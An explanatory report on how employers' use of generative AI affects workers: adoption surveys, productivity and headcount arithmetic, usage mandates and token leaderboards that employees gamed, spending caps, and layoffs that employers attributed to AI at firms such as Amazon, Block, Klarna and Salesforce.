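# How Employers' Use of AI Affects Workers: Jobs, Skills and Working Conditions

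## What changes when an employer introduces an AI tool

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or speech on request. ChatGPT made it widely known after its release in November 2022, and employers have since brought it into offices, call centres, software teams and hospitals. They buy it to do work that staff used to do, to help staff work faster, or to monitor staff. The same product can make work easier or lead to job losses.

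### What the tools do

Most workplace use of AI is fairly ordinary. In a Gallup survey from the second quarter of 2026, 51% of US employees who use AI at work used it for writing and editing, and 49% for search or research (Kemp, 2026, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*). Only 16% used it to help write code, and the same share used it to automate a process. The typical tool is a chatbot or an assistant inside an email program. The worker asks for something, gets a draft, and then edits or discards it.

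An AI agent is a generative AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself. Given a complaint about a missing parcel, an agent can look up the order, check the courier's records, issue a refund and write to the customer, and a person may see the case only if something goes wrong. Large companies are the main users so far. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey for the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

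### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Neither kind of tool replaces a job all at once, because a job consists of many tasks. A support worker reads a request, searches for the relevant policy, writes a reply, corrects the account and sometimes calms down an angry customer. AI may do one of these tasks well and be useless for the next. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) sets out an economic model in which a firm compares the cost of using a person or a machine for each task and picks the cheaper. As AI improves or its price falls, the firm gives more tasks to the machine.

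Jobs do not disappear in proportion to the tasks AI takes over, though, because the tasks in a job are hard to separate. Economists call this task bundling, which *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) defines as a job's need for several tasks that nobody can trade outside the relationship between that worker and that firm. If AI takes over two fifths of the work of a clinic's only receptionist, the clinic still needs a receptionist, but in a team of 100, a manager can combine the remaining tasks into fewer jobs.

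Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Adoption means that an employer buys a tool and rolls it out. An occupation can be highly exposed even if few of its employers have bought a tool, so a forecast based on exposure describes what could happen but not how soon.

Actual use is a third measure. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) measured it in four waves of a US survey between August 2025 and May 2026. The survey showed respondents the ten most important tasks of their occupation, asked which ones they regularly perform, and then asked which of those they had used generative AI for. According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), more than 80% of occupations had at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks had at least half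 of the workers who do them using AI for them.

It also matters how people use a tool. In automating use, AI does the task in place of the worker, as when a chatbot resets passwords with no person involved. In complementary use the worker still does the task, with AI's help. Complementary use is much the commoner by employers' own account. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed a US Census Bureau survey of businesses and found that 66% of firms using AI used it only to assist with tasks. Among firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had done so for only a small number. (About one business in ten answered the survey.)

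An employer may need fewer workers even when AI is "complementary", a term that describes tasks rather than headcount. For example, help from AI might let each person do a quarter more work, so that fewer people are needed even though AI does no task alone.

### Who decides

Executives decide whether to buy AI tools and how much to spend. Among euro-area businesses planning AI investment over the next year, 49% intend to buy technology and software and 46% intend to spend on training, according to a European Central Bank (ECB) survey described in Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026). Executives often make these decisions with limited personal experience of AI. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds regularly used AI, but their use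 averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

Purchasing and legal teams then settle the price, the number of licences, what customer and staff data the supplier may hold, and what the tool may do without a person's approval. Contract dates tend to follow the budget calendar, and economists have used this timing to measure AI's effects. But 32% of McKinsey's survey respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a software product or feature because it could build its own.

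Line managers decide most of what a worker notices, such as whether using the tool is optional, whether targets go up and who gets the time it frees. In Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracking data, employees who strongly agree that their manager supports the team's use of AI are 1.7 times as likely as others in AI-adopting organisations to use it several times a week. Gallup presents manager support as the cause, but causation could partly run the other way, since managers have more reason to encourage a tool where it is useful.

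Workers also decide whether to use AI, sometimes without telling anyone. An employee can paste a report into a personal chatbot account whether or not the company has bought a licence. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms between November 2025 and January 2026, while 18% of firms used it in a business function such as marketing or IT. In some firms, workers used AI that the firm had not formally adopted, while other firms had adopted it without any worker using it for tasks. In Kemp's figures, one in five US employees did not know whether their organisation had integrated AI.

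### One support team, several outcomes

A customer support team of 100 people who each work 40 hours a week might handle 10,000 requests a week. That is 100 requests per person, or 24 minutes each. If searching for information and drafting the reply take 9.6 of those minutes, a new AI tool that halves that time cuts each request to 19.2 minutes. Each person can then handle 125 requests a week, 25% more. Because the other 14.4 minutes stay the same, even a tool that searched and drafted instantly could raise output by no more than two thirds.

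The manager now has three options. The team can handle the same 10,000 requests with 80 people, which means 20 layoffs. All 100 can stay and handle 12,500 requests, if there are that many. Or all 100 can handle the old 10,000 in a 32-hour week, but their weekly pay falls by a fifth unless their hourly wage rises.

A manager can also stop hiring. If 15% of staff leave each year, a team of 100 falls to 80 in about 16 months without layoffs, and for most of that period the staff have some slack. This hurts the people the manager would otherwise have hired, who never learn that there would have been a vacancy.

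All of this assumes that the tool raises output as much as the manager expects. If the manager raises the target by 25%, from 100 to 125 requests a week, but the tool adds only 15%, each person reaches 115 with the same effort as before. To meet the target, staff must work about 9% faster (125 ÷ 115 ≈ 1.087) or work about 43.5 hours a week instead of 40.

A 15% productivity gain from an AI tool is realistic. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), describes a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2023) of a generative AI assistant introduced in stages at a large call centre. The assistant raised productivity by 15% overall. Novice and less-skilled workers resolved 30% more issues per hour, while highly skilled workers gained nothing and the quality of their responses fell slightly. If an employer raised everyone's target by 25%,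 novices could meet it easily, but the most experienced workers would have to find the whole increase themselves. Newer tools may well give larger gains, but when gains are this uneven, a target set from an average will still be too easy for some workers and too hard for others.

The example shows why headcount is a poor summary of what happens to workers. Job quality covers pay, hours, pace, autonomy (how much say people have over how they do the work), use of skill, and security. Each of the manager's options affects different parts of it. Layoffs reduce security, including for the 80 who stay and wonder whether the next tool will replace them. The overambitious target worsens pace but doesn't change security or pay. A rule that staff must send the tool's draft unedited would reduce autonomy and use of skill without changing any number in the example. Because the same productivity gain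 can lead to any of these outcomes, people disagree about whether the technology or the manager is responsible.

Job quality also complicates comparisons between workers who use AI and workers who don't. Jones (2026) reports in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, using Gallup data, that US employees who use AI were more likely to hold quality jobs already. If AI users seem more content, the reason may be their jobs more than the tool.

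### When lower costs keep jobs

The employer can handle 12,500 requests only if there is demand for the extra 2,500. A labour-saving tool can preserve or add jobs mainly by making work cheaper, so that customers buy more of it.

The number of staff a firm needs equals the quantity it sells divided by output per person. If output per person rises by 25%, a firm with 100 staff must sell 25% more to keep them all. The labour cost of each unit falls by 20%, and the price falls by the same percentage under the generous assumptions that labour is the only cost and the firm passes the whole saving on to its customers. Sales growth then depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales grow when the price falls by 1%. With a constant elasticity *e*, the number of staff needed changes by a factor of 1.25^(*e* − 1). The firm would need about 89 people at an elasticity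 of 0.5, 100 at 1 and 125 at 2.

In practice, keeping everyone employed is usually harder. If wages make up 60% of the firm's costs, the price can fall by only 12%, and the elasticity needed to keep everyone rises to about 1.75. If the firm keeps the saving as profit, the price stays the same and customers have no reason to buy more. *AI and jobs* notes that even an improvement that makes workers themselves more productive can reduce employment if the firm cannot expand the machinery they depend on fast enough for output to keep up.

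Demand for customer support is unlikely to grow much in this way, because people usually contact a helpdesk only when they have a problem. Extra demand would have to come from customers who used to give up in the queue, or from longer opening hours. Demand for software is more likely to grow, because most organisations have a backlog of programs they want but cannot afford. Demand can also grow for other tasks in the same job. *AI and jobs* describes how new tasks for people can offset those that are automated, and *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) credits the economist Autor (2015) with a similar point, that automating some activities can increase the demand for others. This growth is not guaranteed, and the effect on jobs at one firm can differ from the effect across its industry. A company that cuts its prices may keep all its staff by taking customers from a rival that then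 lays people off.

### How many employers and workers use AI

The longest-running American count of employers that use AI comes from the Census Bureau, which surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied, a consultancy) tabulates the results, and *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) breaks them down by firm size. For workers, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports the same survey that Bick and colleagues used, and *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of 38,375 US adults.

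| Who | What they report | Share | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US employers | AI in any business function, last two weeks | 25.0% | to 1 Nov 2026 | Kent Applied |
| US employers with 250+ staff | the same | 40.7% | average of six surveys to early Oct 2026 | Willison |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | firm actively uses AI | 69% | published Feb 2026 | Yotzov and colleagues |
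| US employees | employer has integrated AI | 49% | Aug 2026 | Gallup |
| US employees | use AI at work a few times a year / a few times a week / daily (each or more often) | 53% / 32% / 16% | Aug 2026 | Gallup |
| US workers aged 18–64 | use generative AI for their job | 45.2% | May 2026 | Nordqvist |
| US workers | use AI for work at least monthly | 45% | summer 2026 | Lazer and colleagues |
| Euro-area workers | use AI at least weekly / daily | 44% / 18% | published Nov 2026 | Business Quarter |

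Estimates of how many employers use AI vary widely, and much of the difference comes from how firms are counted. The Census Bureau's 18% adoption rate counts every firm equally, whatever its size. Firms with 250 or more staff are 0.9% of US firms but have 56.2% of the employment, as TechInformed reported from a Federal Reserve note (2026) comparing the main surveys. TechInformed uses this to reconcile the 18% rate with a 78% estimate that weights firms by employment. But weighting the Census Bureau's own figures by employment raises 18% only to 32%, so the rest of the gap must come from what the surveys ask and who answers them. For example, SIEPR reports that more than half the clients of Ramp, an expense management company, pay for AI, but those clients lean towards technology firms.

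The wording of a survey question can greatly change the measured rate of AI use. Until November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 12% of the largest firms said yes that September. The Bureau then asked about "any of its business functions", and by February 2026 the share was around 30%. Part of that increase comes from the change in wording. Under the broader question, use among all employers still rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. This was higher than businesses had expected. The Census Bureau reported in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) that, in surveys from December to May, between 20% and 23% expected to be using AI within six months.

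Results from the worker surveys are closer to one another. The euro-area weekly figure is higher than the American one partly because it includes people who use AI once a week, whom Gallup's "a few times a week" measure leaves out. In Europe, the share of workers using AI at all for their work rose from 26% in 2024 to 52% in 2026. Use differs far more between industries than between these surveys. In Gallup's August data, 44% of US technology employees and 29% of those in finance used AI daily, while no industry outside technology, finance and professional services passed 17%.

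Generative AI still accounted for only 6.3% of all US working hours in May 2026, according to Nordqvist, and saved time equal to 2.2% of hours. Lazer and colleagues found that the 9% of workers who say AI saves them eight or more hours a week account for more than half of all the hours saved. Many workers have the tools but do not use them. In August 2026, 49% of US employees said their employer had integrated AI, but only 32% used it several times a week. About a third of euro-area workers who do not use AI said one reason was its limited relevance to their tasks.

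## How managers get staff to use AI

Executives who have paid for AI licences want more of their staff to use them. Since 2025, many have gone from offering the tools to requiring staff to use them, and then to measuring how much each person uses them.

### From offer to requirement

Managers often start with a memo. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of Shopify, which makes software for online shops, published one that made AI use a basic expectation for all staff. He also required teams to show why AI could not do the work before they asked for more people. That is hard to prove, because the tools may improve before a new person starts, and managers must still show that there is enough work for another person. The rule will probably slow hiring.

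Julia Liuson, a president at Microsoft, told staff in a memo that using AI was "no longer optional", according to HCAMag's *Amazon workers are gaming the AI leaderboard. HR built it*. A spokesperson later said that Microsoft did not formally review employees' AI use.

Other employers check whether staff use AI. In February 2026 Accenture, a consulting firm with almost 800,000 staff, began collecting data on how often some senior employees logged in to its AI tools each week. It told associate directors and senior managers that promotion to leadership would require "regular adoption" and that their use of the tools would be a visible factor in that summer's promotion decisions, according to The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026). Staff in 12 European countries and those working on US federal contracts were exempt. Three executives at the Big Four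 accounting and consulting firms said that senior managers and partners had been harder to persuade to use AI than junior staff, which helps explain why the policy targeted senior people.

Accenture said that serving clients well requires the latest tools. Two people familiar with the policy claimed that some of the tools were "broken slop generators". One of them, whom the policy did not affect, said they would "quit immediately" if it did. Two critics are too few to represent a workforce of that size, but their complaint exposes a weakness in the measure, which counts someone as an adopter even if they log in, find the tool useless and close it.

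The accounting and consulting firm KPMG went further and made AI use part of everyone's annual review. Booth (2025) reported in *KPMG Staff to Be Rated on AI Usage in Yearly Performance Reviews* that managers would assess staff in 2026 on how well they had met the firm's AI objectives. KPMG was already tracking use with data from tools such as Microsoft's Copilot. Samantha Gloede, its global head of risk services, said the monitoring was not "for policing's sake" and that the firm wanted everyone to use the tools because they were the best way to do the job.

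KPMG's US advisory business, which has about 10,000 staff, has a dashboard where employees can compare their AI use with their peers'. The target is 75%, which People Matters says means using AI on roughly three quarters of working days. In a month with 20 working days, an employee could meet it by asking one trivial question on each of 15 days. According to Outlook Business, some employees told reporters that simple prompts inflate the figures and that the dashboard misses some real uses. KPMG says regular users produce better work and feel less stress, but people who already work well may simply be quicker to take up AI.

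KPMG's own research suggests that using AI often is only part of using it well. Its study with the University of Texas at Austin linked sophisticated use to four habits: returning to AI often, refining its output persistently, making ambitious first requests and choosing deliberately among tools. The 75% target roughly measures the first habit.

### What a token count measures

Technology companies mostly track staff's AI use by counting tokens. A token is a small piece of text that an AI model reads or writes, about three quarters of a word on average, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026). *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) quotes an OpenAI estimate that a prompt of one or two sentences takes about 30 tokens.

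Tokens are easy to count because AI suppliers charge by the token and so record how many each account uses. A manager can get a figure for every employee, updated daily, in the same unit for a lawyer and a programmer. Judging the quality of their work takes someone who understands it and has time to read it.

An employee's token count roughly tracks how much they use a chatbot, but it can be badly misleading for AI agents. An agent works in steps, and at each step the model typically rereads everything that has happened so far. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 + 4,000 + … + 20,000 = 110,000 tokens in a ten-step task and about 10.1 million in a 100-step task. An agent that fails after 100 steps therefore uses about 90 times as many tokens as one that finishes the job in ten, which puts the employee with the failed run far ahead in a ranking by tokens.

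### The rankings at Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Competing to use as many tokens as possible became known as "tokenmaxxing". The best-known case was at Meta, the owner of Facebook, where an employee built a ranking called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude models. It covered the company's more than 85,000 staff, listed the top 250 users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". The ranking was gone two days after the news site The Information reported on it in early April 2026.

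Over 30 days the ranking recorded about 60 trillion tokens, or around 700 million per employee, equivalent to more than 500 million words. Almost all of that must have come from agents. At $5 per million tokens, the price Munis uses, the total would have cost $300 million. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, puts it at $900 million at list prices and thinks Meta probably paid much less, though still perhaps more than $100 million. The estimates differ so much because prices vary with the model and the discount, so the cost can't be worked out from the token count alone.

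Meta said that the employee took the ranking down voluntarily, not at the company's request. According to the notice on the page, the reason was the leak of its data. Engineers at Meta told Gergely that people near the top of the ranking produced throwaway work and that careless AI-written code seemed to have caused some outages. One long-serving engineer suspected that the company wanted the extra activity as training data for its next coding model, but offered no evidence beyond the company's incentive to collect it. Staff had reason to look busy with AI because Meta had told them that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and they were worried about coming layoffs.

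Microsoft has had a ranking of AI token use since January 2026. An engineer who was fairly new to the company told Gergely how to inflate the numbers. The engineer asks AI about things that are already in the documentation, which takes ten times as long as reading it, and has AI build throwaway prototypes of features. The engineer does this to avoid looking like someone who uses too little AI, not to reach the top of the ranking.

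Salesforce, a business software company, showed its engineers the minimum they were expected to spend, at one point $170 a month across two coding tools, and let them look up what any colleague had spent. Many aimed to spend slightly more than average. If each developer spent 5% more than the previous month's average, the bill would rise by about 80% in a year, even if the work stayed the same.

Amazon's case is the best documented, and the company and its workers disagree about it most. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI tools every week and tracked token consumption on internal rankings, according to a Financial Times investigation in May 2026 that HCAMag describes. Some employees raised their scores by running unnecessary tasks on MeshClaw, Amazon's in-house tool for building agents. Because MeshClaw can send messages and start the release of new code, these tasks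 could have consequences beyond their cost. Amazon said it would not use the token statistics in performance evaluations, but one employee told the newspaper, "Managers are looking at it." Amazon had by then restricted the statistics, at first visible to everyone, to each employee and their manager. This spared employees embarrassment in front of colleagues, but the managers who write their reviews could still see the figures.

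By early June Amazon had closed one of the rankings, KiroRank, which awarded badges for using tools including its coding assistant, Kiro. Amazon announced that the ranking had achieved its goal of raising awareness, but employees suspected that management wanted to stop the waste. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, said that the ranking was well meant but had created extra costs, and asked staff not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI", according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*.

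According to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026), a spokesperson said that employees had built KiroRank as an experiment without formal approval, and that Amazon neither requires teams to use AI nor treats usage as a performance metric. One employee contradicted this, telling 404 Media of cheating after management complained of too little AI use; in Tech Newsday's version, the complaint came in a performance review. This single anonymous account could reflect one overzealous manager, but the 80% target existed, and workers cannot easily tell company policy from a manager's opinion.

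### Why the numbers stop working

Setting targets for AI use runs into what economists call Goodhart's law. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, gives the usual wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Before anyone sets a target, people who find AI useful tend to use it more, so heavy use is a reasonable sign of who could teach the others. Once heavy use earns approval, people who find AI useless have a reason to use it too, and heavy use is no longer a good sign of who could teach. Something similar happened years ago, when managers counted lines of code and programmers wrote longer programs.

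Token use is unusually easy to fake because the employer pays for the tokens and an agent can use them up unattended, whereas faking a sale requires inventing a customer. The amount wasted depends on the measure. KPMG's target rewards only the first prompt of the day, so faking it wastes very little, but a ranking rewards extra use without limit, so faking it can waste much more.

Shopify introduced its ranking in 2025 and, by its own account, ran into less trouble. It renamed the ranking a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. If an employee's spending spikes within a day, the company cuts off their access until they confirm that the spike was deliberate. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, also asks the top spenders what they are building. His questions probably do the most to prevent gaming, because employees who have to explain their spending need something to show for it.

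How many workers fake their AI use is unknown, because the evidence that some do comes from people who chose to talk to journalists, mostly engineers at a handful of very large technology companies. Polls on the pressure to use AI are little help. HCAMag quotes figures that 59% of executives would replace workers who resist AI, and that nearly a quarter of workers would consider leaving if forced to use it in ways they did not support, but it gives no sample sizes. Such polls also often come from companies that sell AI tools or training, which profit when executives worry about falling behind.

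### The case for pushing

Managers still have good reasons to push staff to use AI. Workers can't know which of their tasks it helps with until they try it, and first attempts often go badly. Failed attempts set the worker back immediately, especially if targets stay the same, while much of the benefit of experimenting may go to the employer. Without a push, workers will probably experiment less than would be worthwhile. Their opinions also go out of date, since anyone who gave up on a chatbot in 2024 was judging a much weaker tool than today's.

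Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, disliked Amazon's rankings but told Roytburg that most people will not try something new without an incentive. Shopify's ranking seems to have worked as an incentive in 2025, when coding tools were worse and developers were unsure about them. In Danish surveys, workers also reported larger benefits from chatbots when their employer encouraged using them.

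But the argument supports a much milder policy than most of those above. It justifies giving people time to try the tools and asking what they found, but not setting a quota for people who have tried AI and found little use for it. The companies that pushed hardest also had other motives. Amazon and Microsoft sell AI, and Accenture sells advice on adopting it, so heavy use by their own staff is good advertising.

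### When the bills arrived

Cost did more than the gaming to end the rankings. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes its money from the chips that process tokens, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. Counting only salary and tokens, that engineer would have to produce at least 50% more to keep the cost per unit of output from rising. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive. If so, the spending was a bargain, but a company cannot set everyone's budget by its best engineer. A 15% rise in output would justify about $75,000 of tokens for Huang's engineer, and much less for most workers.

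By summer many companies were adding up what their use of AI cost. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that bills had tripled even as the price of a token fell sharply, because agents call a model over and over. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, told the Associated Press (carried by ABC News) that token costs at the large businesses Bain advises were doubling almost every other month. At $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers, the bill is $4 million a month, which managers had not budgeted for.

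AT&T limited some employees' access to a coding assistant in June, and Meta reportedly began to rein in spending on the AI tools its staff had been competing to use. Uber capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee, shortly after one of its executives said that AI's productivity gains were not clear enough to justify the cost (Landymore, 2026, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*). Microsoft also introduced limits in August (Moore, 2026, *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'*). Some companies adopted software that sends easy requests, such as writing an email, to cheaper models.

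*Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) reported that in October the firm began centrally funding only $29 of Claude use per person per month. Many employees who need more have to find a project to charge it to. Some had been spending $500 to $1,000 a month, and one lost access. Accenture said that it gives all its people AI and aims for "the right tool for the right work". It also denied having set a "firm limit" in a reply to Forbes, quoted in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026). Eight months earlier, the firm had made AI use a condition of promotion for its senior staff. The two policies are compatible because logging in every week costs almost nothing, but a consultant who had rebuilt their work around the tool now has to justify the expense to a project manager.

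The limits apply to spending, and AI is still part of performance reviews. Stoller (2026) reported in December, in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*, that the cybersecurity company Mimecast had made AI a factor in this year's reviews and that about half of its employees had set themselves AI goals. Tim Seamans, who leads its AI work, said that the company rewards only the value people create, not how much they use AI or how much time they save. Bonuses depend partly on company results. Yet managers receive regular reports, compiled by AI agents, on each employee's AI use and token efficiency, and Seamans said that people who do not adopt an "AI-native mindset" would tend to fall short in their reviews. As a perk, employees who earn higher AI certifications get a larger token allowance.

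## Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

In the first eleven months of 2026, US employers announced 142,393 job cuts that they attributed to AI, about a fifth of all the cuts they announced. They announced 20,992 of these in November alone. Both figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago outplacement firm that employers pay to help laid-off workers find new jobs. The figures measure planned cuts for which employers gave AI as the reason, not the number of workers AI has replaced, although people often read them that way.

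### How Challenger counts job cuts

Each month Challenger adds up the layoffs that companies announce or report to state labour departments and sorts them by industry, state and the employer's stated reason. The reasons include economic conditions, site closures, restructuring and, since 2023, AI. Challenger does not verify them, as Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) notes.

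Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November and 692,510 in the year so far, according to the firm's own report (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Cuts attributed to AI therefore made up 28% of the November total and 21% of the year-to-date total, the same shares that news outlets reported. Employers attributed 54,694 cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2025, so the number has grown by 160%.

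AI-attributed job cuts have not grown steadily. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May, according to CME Group (2026), and for 1,265 in October. May and November together make up 42% of the year's AI total, while the count rose by only about 8,700 from August to October. The monthly figure mostly reflects when a few large companies publish their plans, rather than changes in what AI tools can do.

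One company's plan can greatly change a month's total. In November, Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, said that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and it named AI among the reasons. That month consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, announced 15,790, up from 1,380. Challenger does not break down its industry totals by company, but this plan probably accounts for most of both increases. If Challenger listed AI as the reason for these cuts, they could also account for most of November's AI total.

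Those jobs will go over about four years, some through retirement and resignation, but Challenger counts the whole plan in the month it is announced. CME Group cautions that the count does not separate layoffs due soon from those due much later, and some announced cuts never happen. The plan also gave several reasons, and a count that lists each cut under a single reason can't show that AI was perhaps a third of the explanation.

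Total announced cuts fell by 41% over the same eleven months, from 1,170,821 to 692,510. The fall is some evidence against a wave of AI layoffs, but more than half of it came from government, where announced cuts dropped by 92% after an exceptional 2025. The smaller total also increases AI's share of cuts. This year's AI cuts would have been 12% of 2025's total.

In recent years, US employers have laid off or discharged roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Challenger's count of job cuts attributed to AI averages about 13,000 a month, less than 1% of that total. It also excludes jobs that employers quietly leave unfilled, which may account for much of AI's effect. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market analytics firm Lightcast, said in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that the labour data do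 not show AI replacing workers en masse. Payroll records are better evidence on that question than layoff announcements.

### What happened at five employers

Amazon has explained its job cuts in several ways. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that the company expected generative AI to reduce its corporate workforce "in the next few years", as quoted in the New York City Comptroller's *This Report Was Not AI-Generated*. In October Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts. Beth Galetti, its head of human resources, told staff that AI was the most transformative technology since the internet and that Amazon needed fewer layers to move quickly. Many took this to mean that AI was replacing the 14,000 workers. Two days later Jassy told investors that the cuts were about culture, and not really about money or, for now, AI. He said the company had grown fast and accumulated too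 many layers of management. When Amazon cut 16,000 more jobs in January 2026, Galetti again talked about layers and bureaucracy.

These statements don't strictly contradict one another. Jassy's forecast was about the next few years, and Galetti presented AI as a reason to reorganise, not as a replacement for the departing employees. But Amazon never said which of their tasks AI had taken over, and anyone who counted the October cuts as AI layoffs would have had to remove them from the count within the week.

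Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, announced in February 2026 that it would cut its workforce from more than 10,000 people to just under 6,000. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that the business was strong and that a much smaller team using the company's AI tools could do more and do it better. The share price rose by more than 20% in after-hours trading. 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, lists Block with Snap and Atlassian among the technology companies that cited AI when making large job cuts in 2026.

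Over-hiring may also explain Block's cut. The company had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 and almost 13,000 at the end of 2023, and Dorsey conceded that it had over-hired during the pandemic. Even after the cut, it is about 50% larger than in 2019. Its engineers used AI agents heavily, including one that Block built, so AI may well have made some of the cut possible. But Dorsey's announcement discussed smaller, flatter teams rather than particular tasks, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 4,000 job cuts were due to AI.

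In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that a customer service chatbot built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of all its service chats. Klarna estimated that this was the work of 700 full-time agents. That implies about 150 chats per agent per working day, so many of the chats must have been very short or simple. Klarna also reported that customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11 and that repeat enquiries fell by 25%. Outside contractors employed most of the agents, so Klarna could shrink its customer service without laying off many of its own people. Its own headcount also fell, from about 5,500 to 3,400 in two years, mostly because it stopped replacing people who left.

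In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people to work remotely on flexible hours, so that a customer could always reach a human. It kept the chatbot, and by late 2025 said that it was doing the work of 853 agents, so commentators went too far when they treated the new hiring as proof that the chatbot had failed. Klarna's mistake was to rely on AI even for the kinds of chat it handled badly.

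In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the case to Australia's workplace tribunal. It said that call volumes were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted it had been wrong to judge the jobs redundant, and let the 45 workers choose whether to stay.

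The bank's claim that saving 2,000 calls a week justified cutting 45 jobs looked doubtful from the start. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, or the working week of nine people. Allowing for breaks and the gaps between calls, it might be 15 people. The average call would have to last 50 minutes to fill 45 jobs. The bank may have had other reasons for cutting that many.

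The best-documented case of AI taking over employees' work is at Salesforce. In 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said it had reduced its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. The company had put its own AI agents on its help site the previous autumn. Benioff said agents and people had since handled about 1.5 million conversations each, with similar customer satisfaction scores. These figures are roughly consistent, since AI took on half of the conversations and the staff shrank by 44%. Not all 4,000 people lost their jobs, because Salesforce said it had stopped filling support vacancies and had moved hundreds of staff to sales and other teams. All of these figures come from Salesforce, which sells the agents and has an incentive to present them as a success. Still, it gave the task, the date and the volume of work, while most employers that cite AI give none of these.

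### Why employers overstate or understate AI's part

AI-washing means attributing job cuts to AI when they were made mainly for other reasons. The usual motive is to please investors. Blaming AI makes executives look modern, whereas admitting that sales are weak or that the company hired too many people in 2021 reflects badly on them. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told CFO Brew (2026), in *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear*, that some of the announcements are spin and "the kind of thing investors want to hear". Block's share price suggests that investors do welcome such announcements.

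Executives also need to show a return on their AI spending, and a smaller payroll is the easiest one to demonstrate. Daniel Zhao, an economist at the jobs site Glassdoor, told CFO Brew that many current layoffs shift money within the company instead of replacing anyone. A company cuts staff on one product to pay for another in which it plans to use more AI. In that case, AI is a cause of the layoff because of its cost, even though it does none of the work that those people did. It seems unfair to call such a layoff AI-washing or to count it as automation.

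In November 2025, employers cited restructuring for 20,217 job cuts and AI for 6,280, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas's *Challenger Report* (2025). A company that reorganises its teams around AI tools could truthfully give either reason for its cuts.

Other employers have good reasons to keep quiet about AI. Sarah Rodehorst, chief executive of Onwards HR, which sells software for managing layoffs, told Bloomberg that there is "real reputational risk" in blaming AI (interview reproduced in Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI*, 2025). Customers may object, and the remaining staff may become less willing to use a tool blamed for their colleagues' layoffs. Naming AI can also bring legal trouble, since it gives a union or a regulator a specific claim to test, as when Commonwealth Bank's union checked the call volumes.

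Employers can overstate or understate AI's role in layoffs, probably depending on their audience. An executive gains by mentioning AI on an earnings call, but a human resources department filling in a government form does not.

### What New York employers declared

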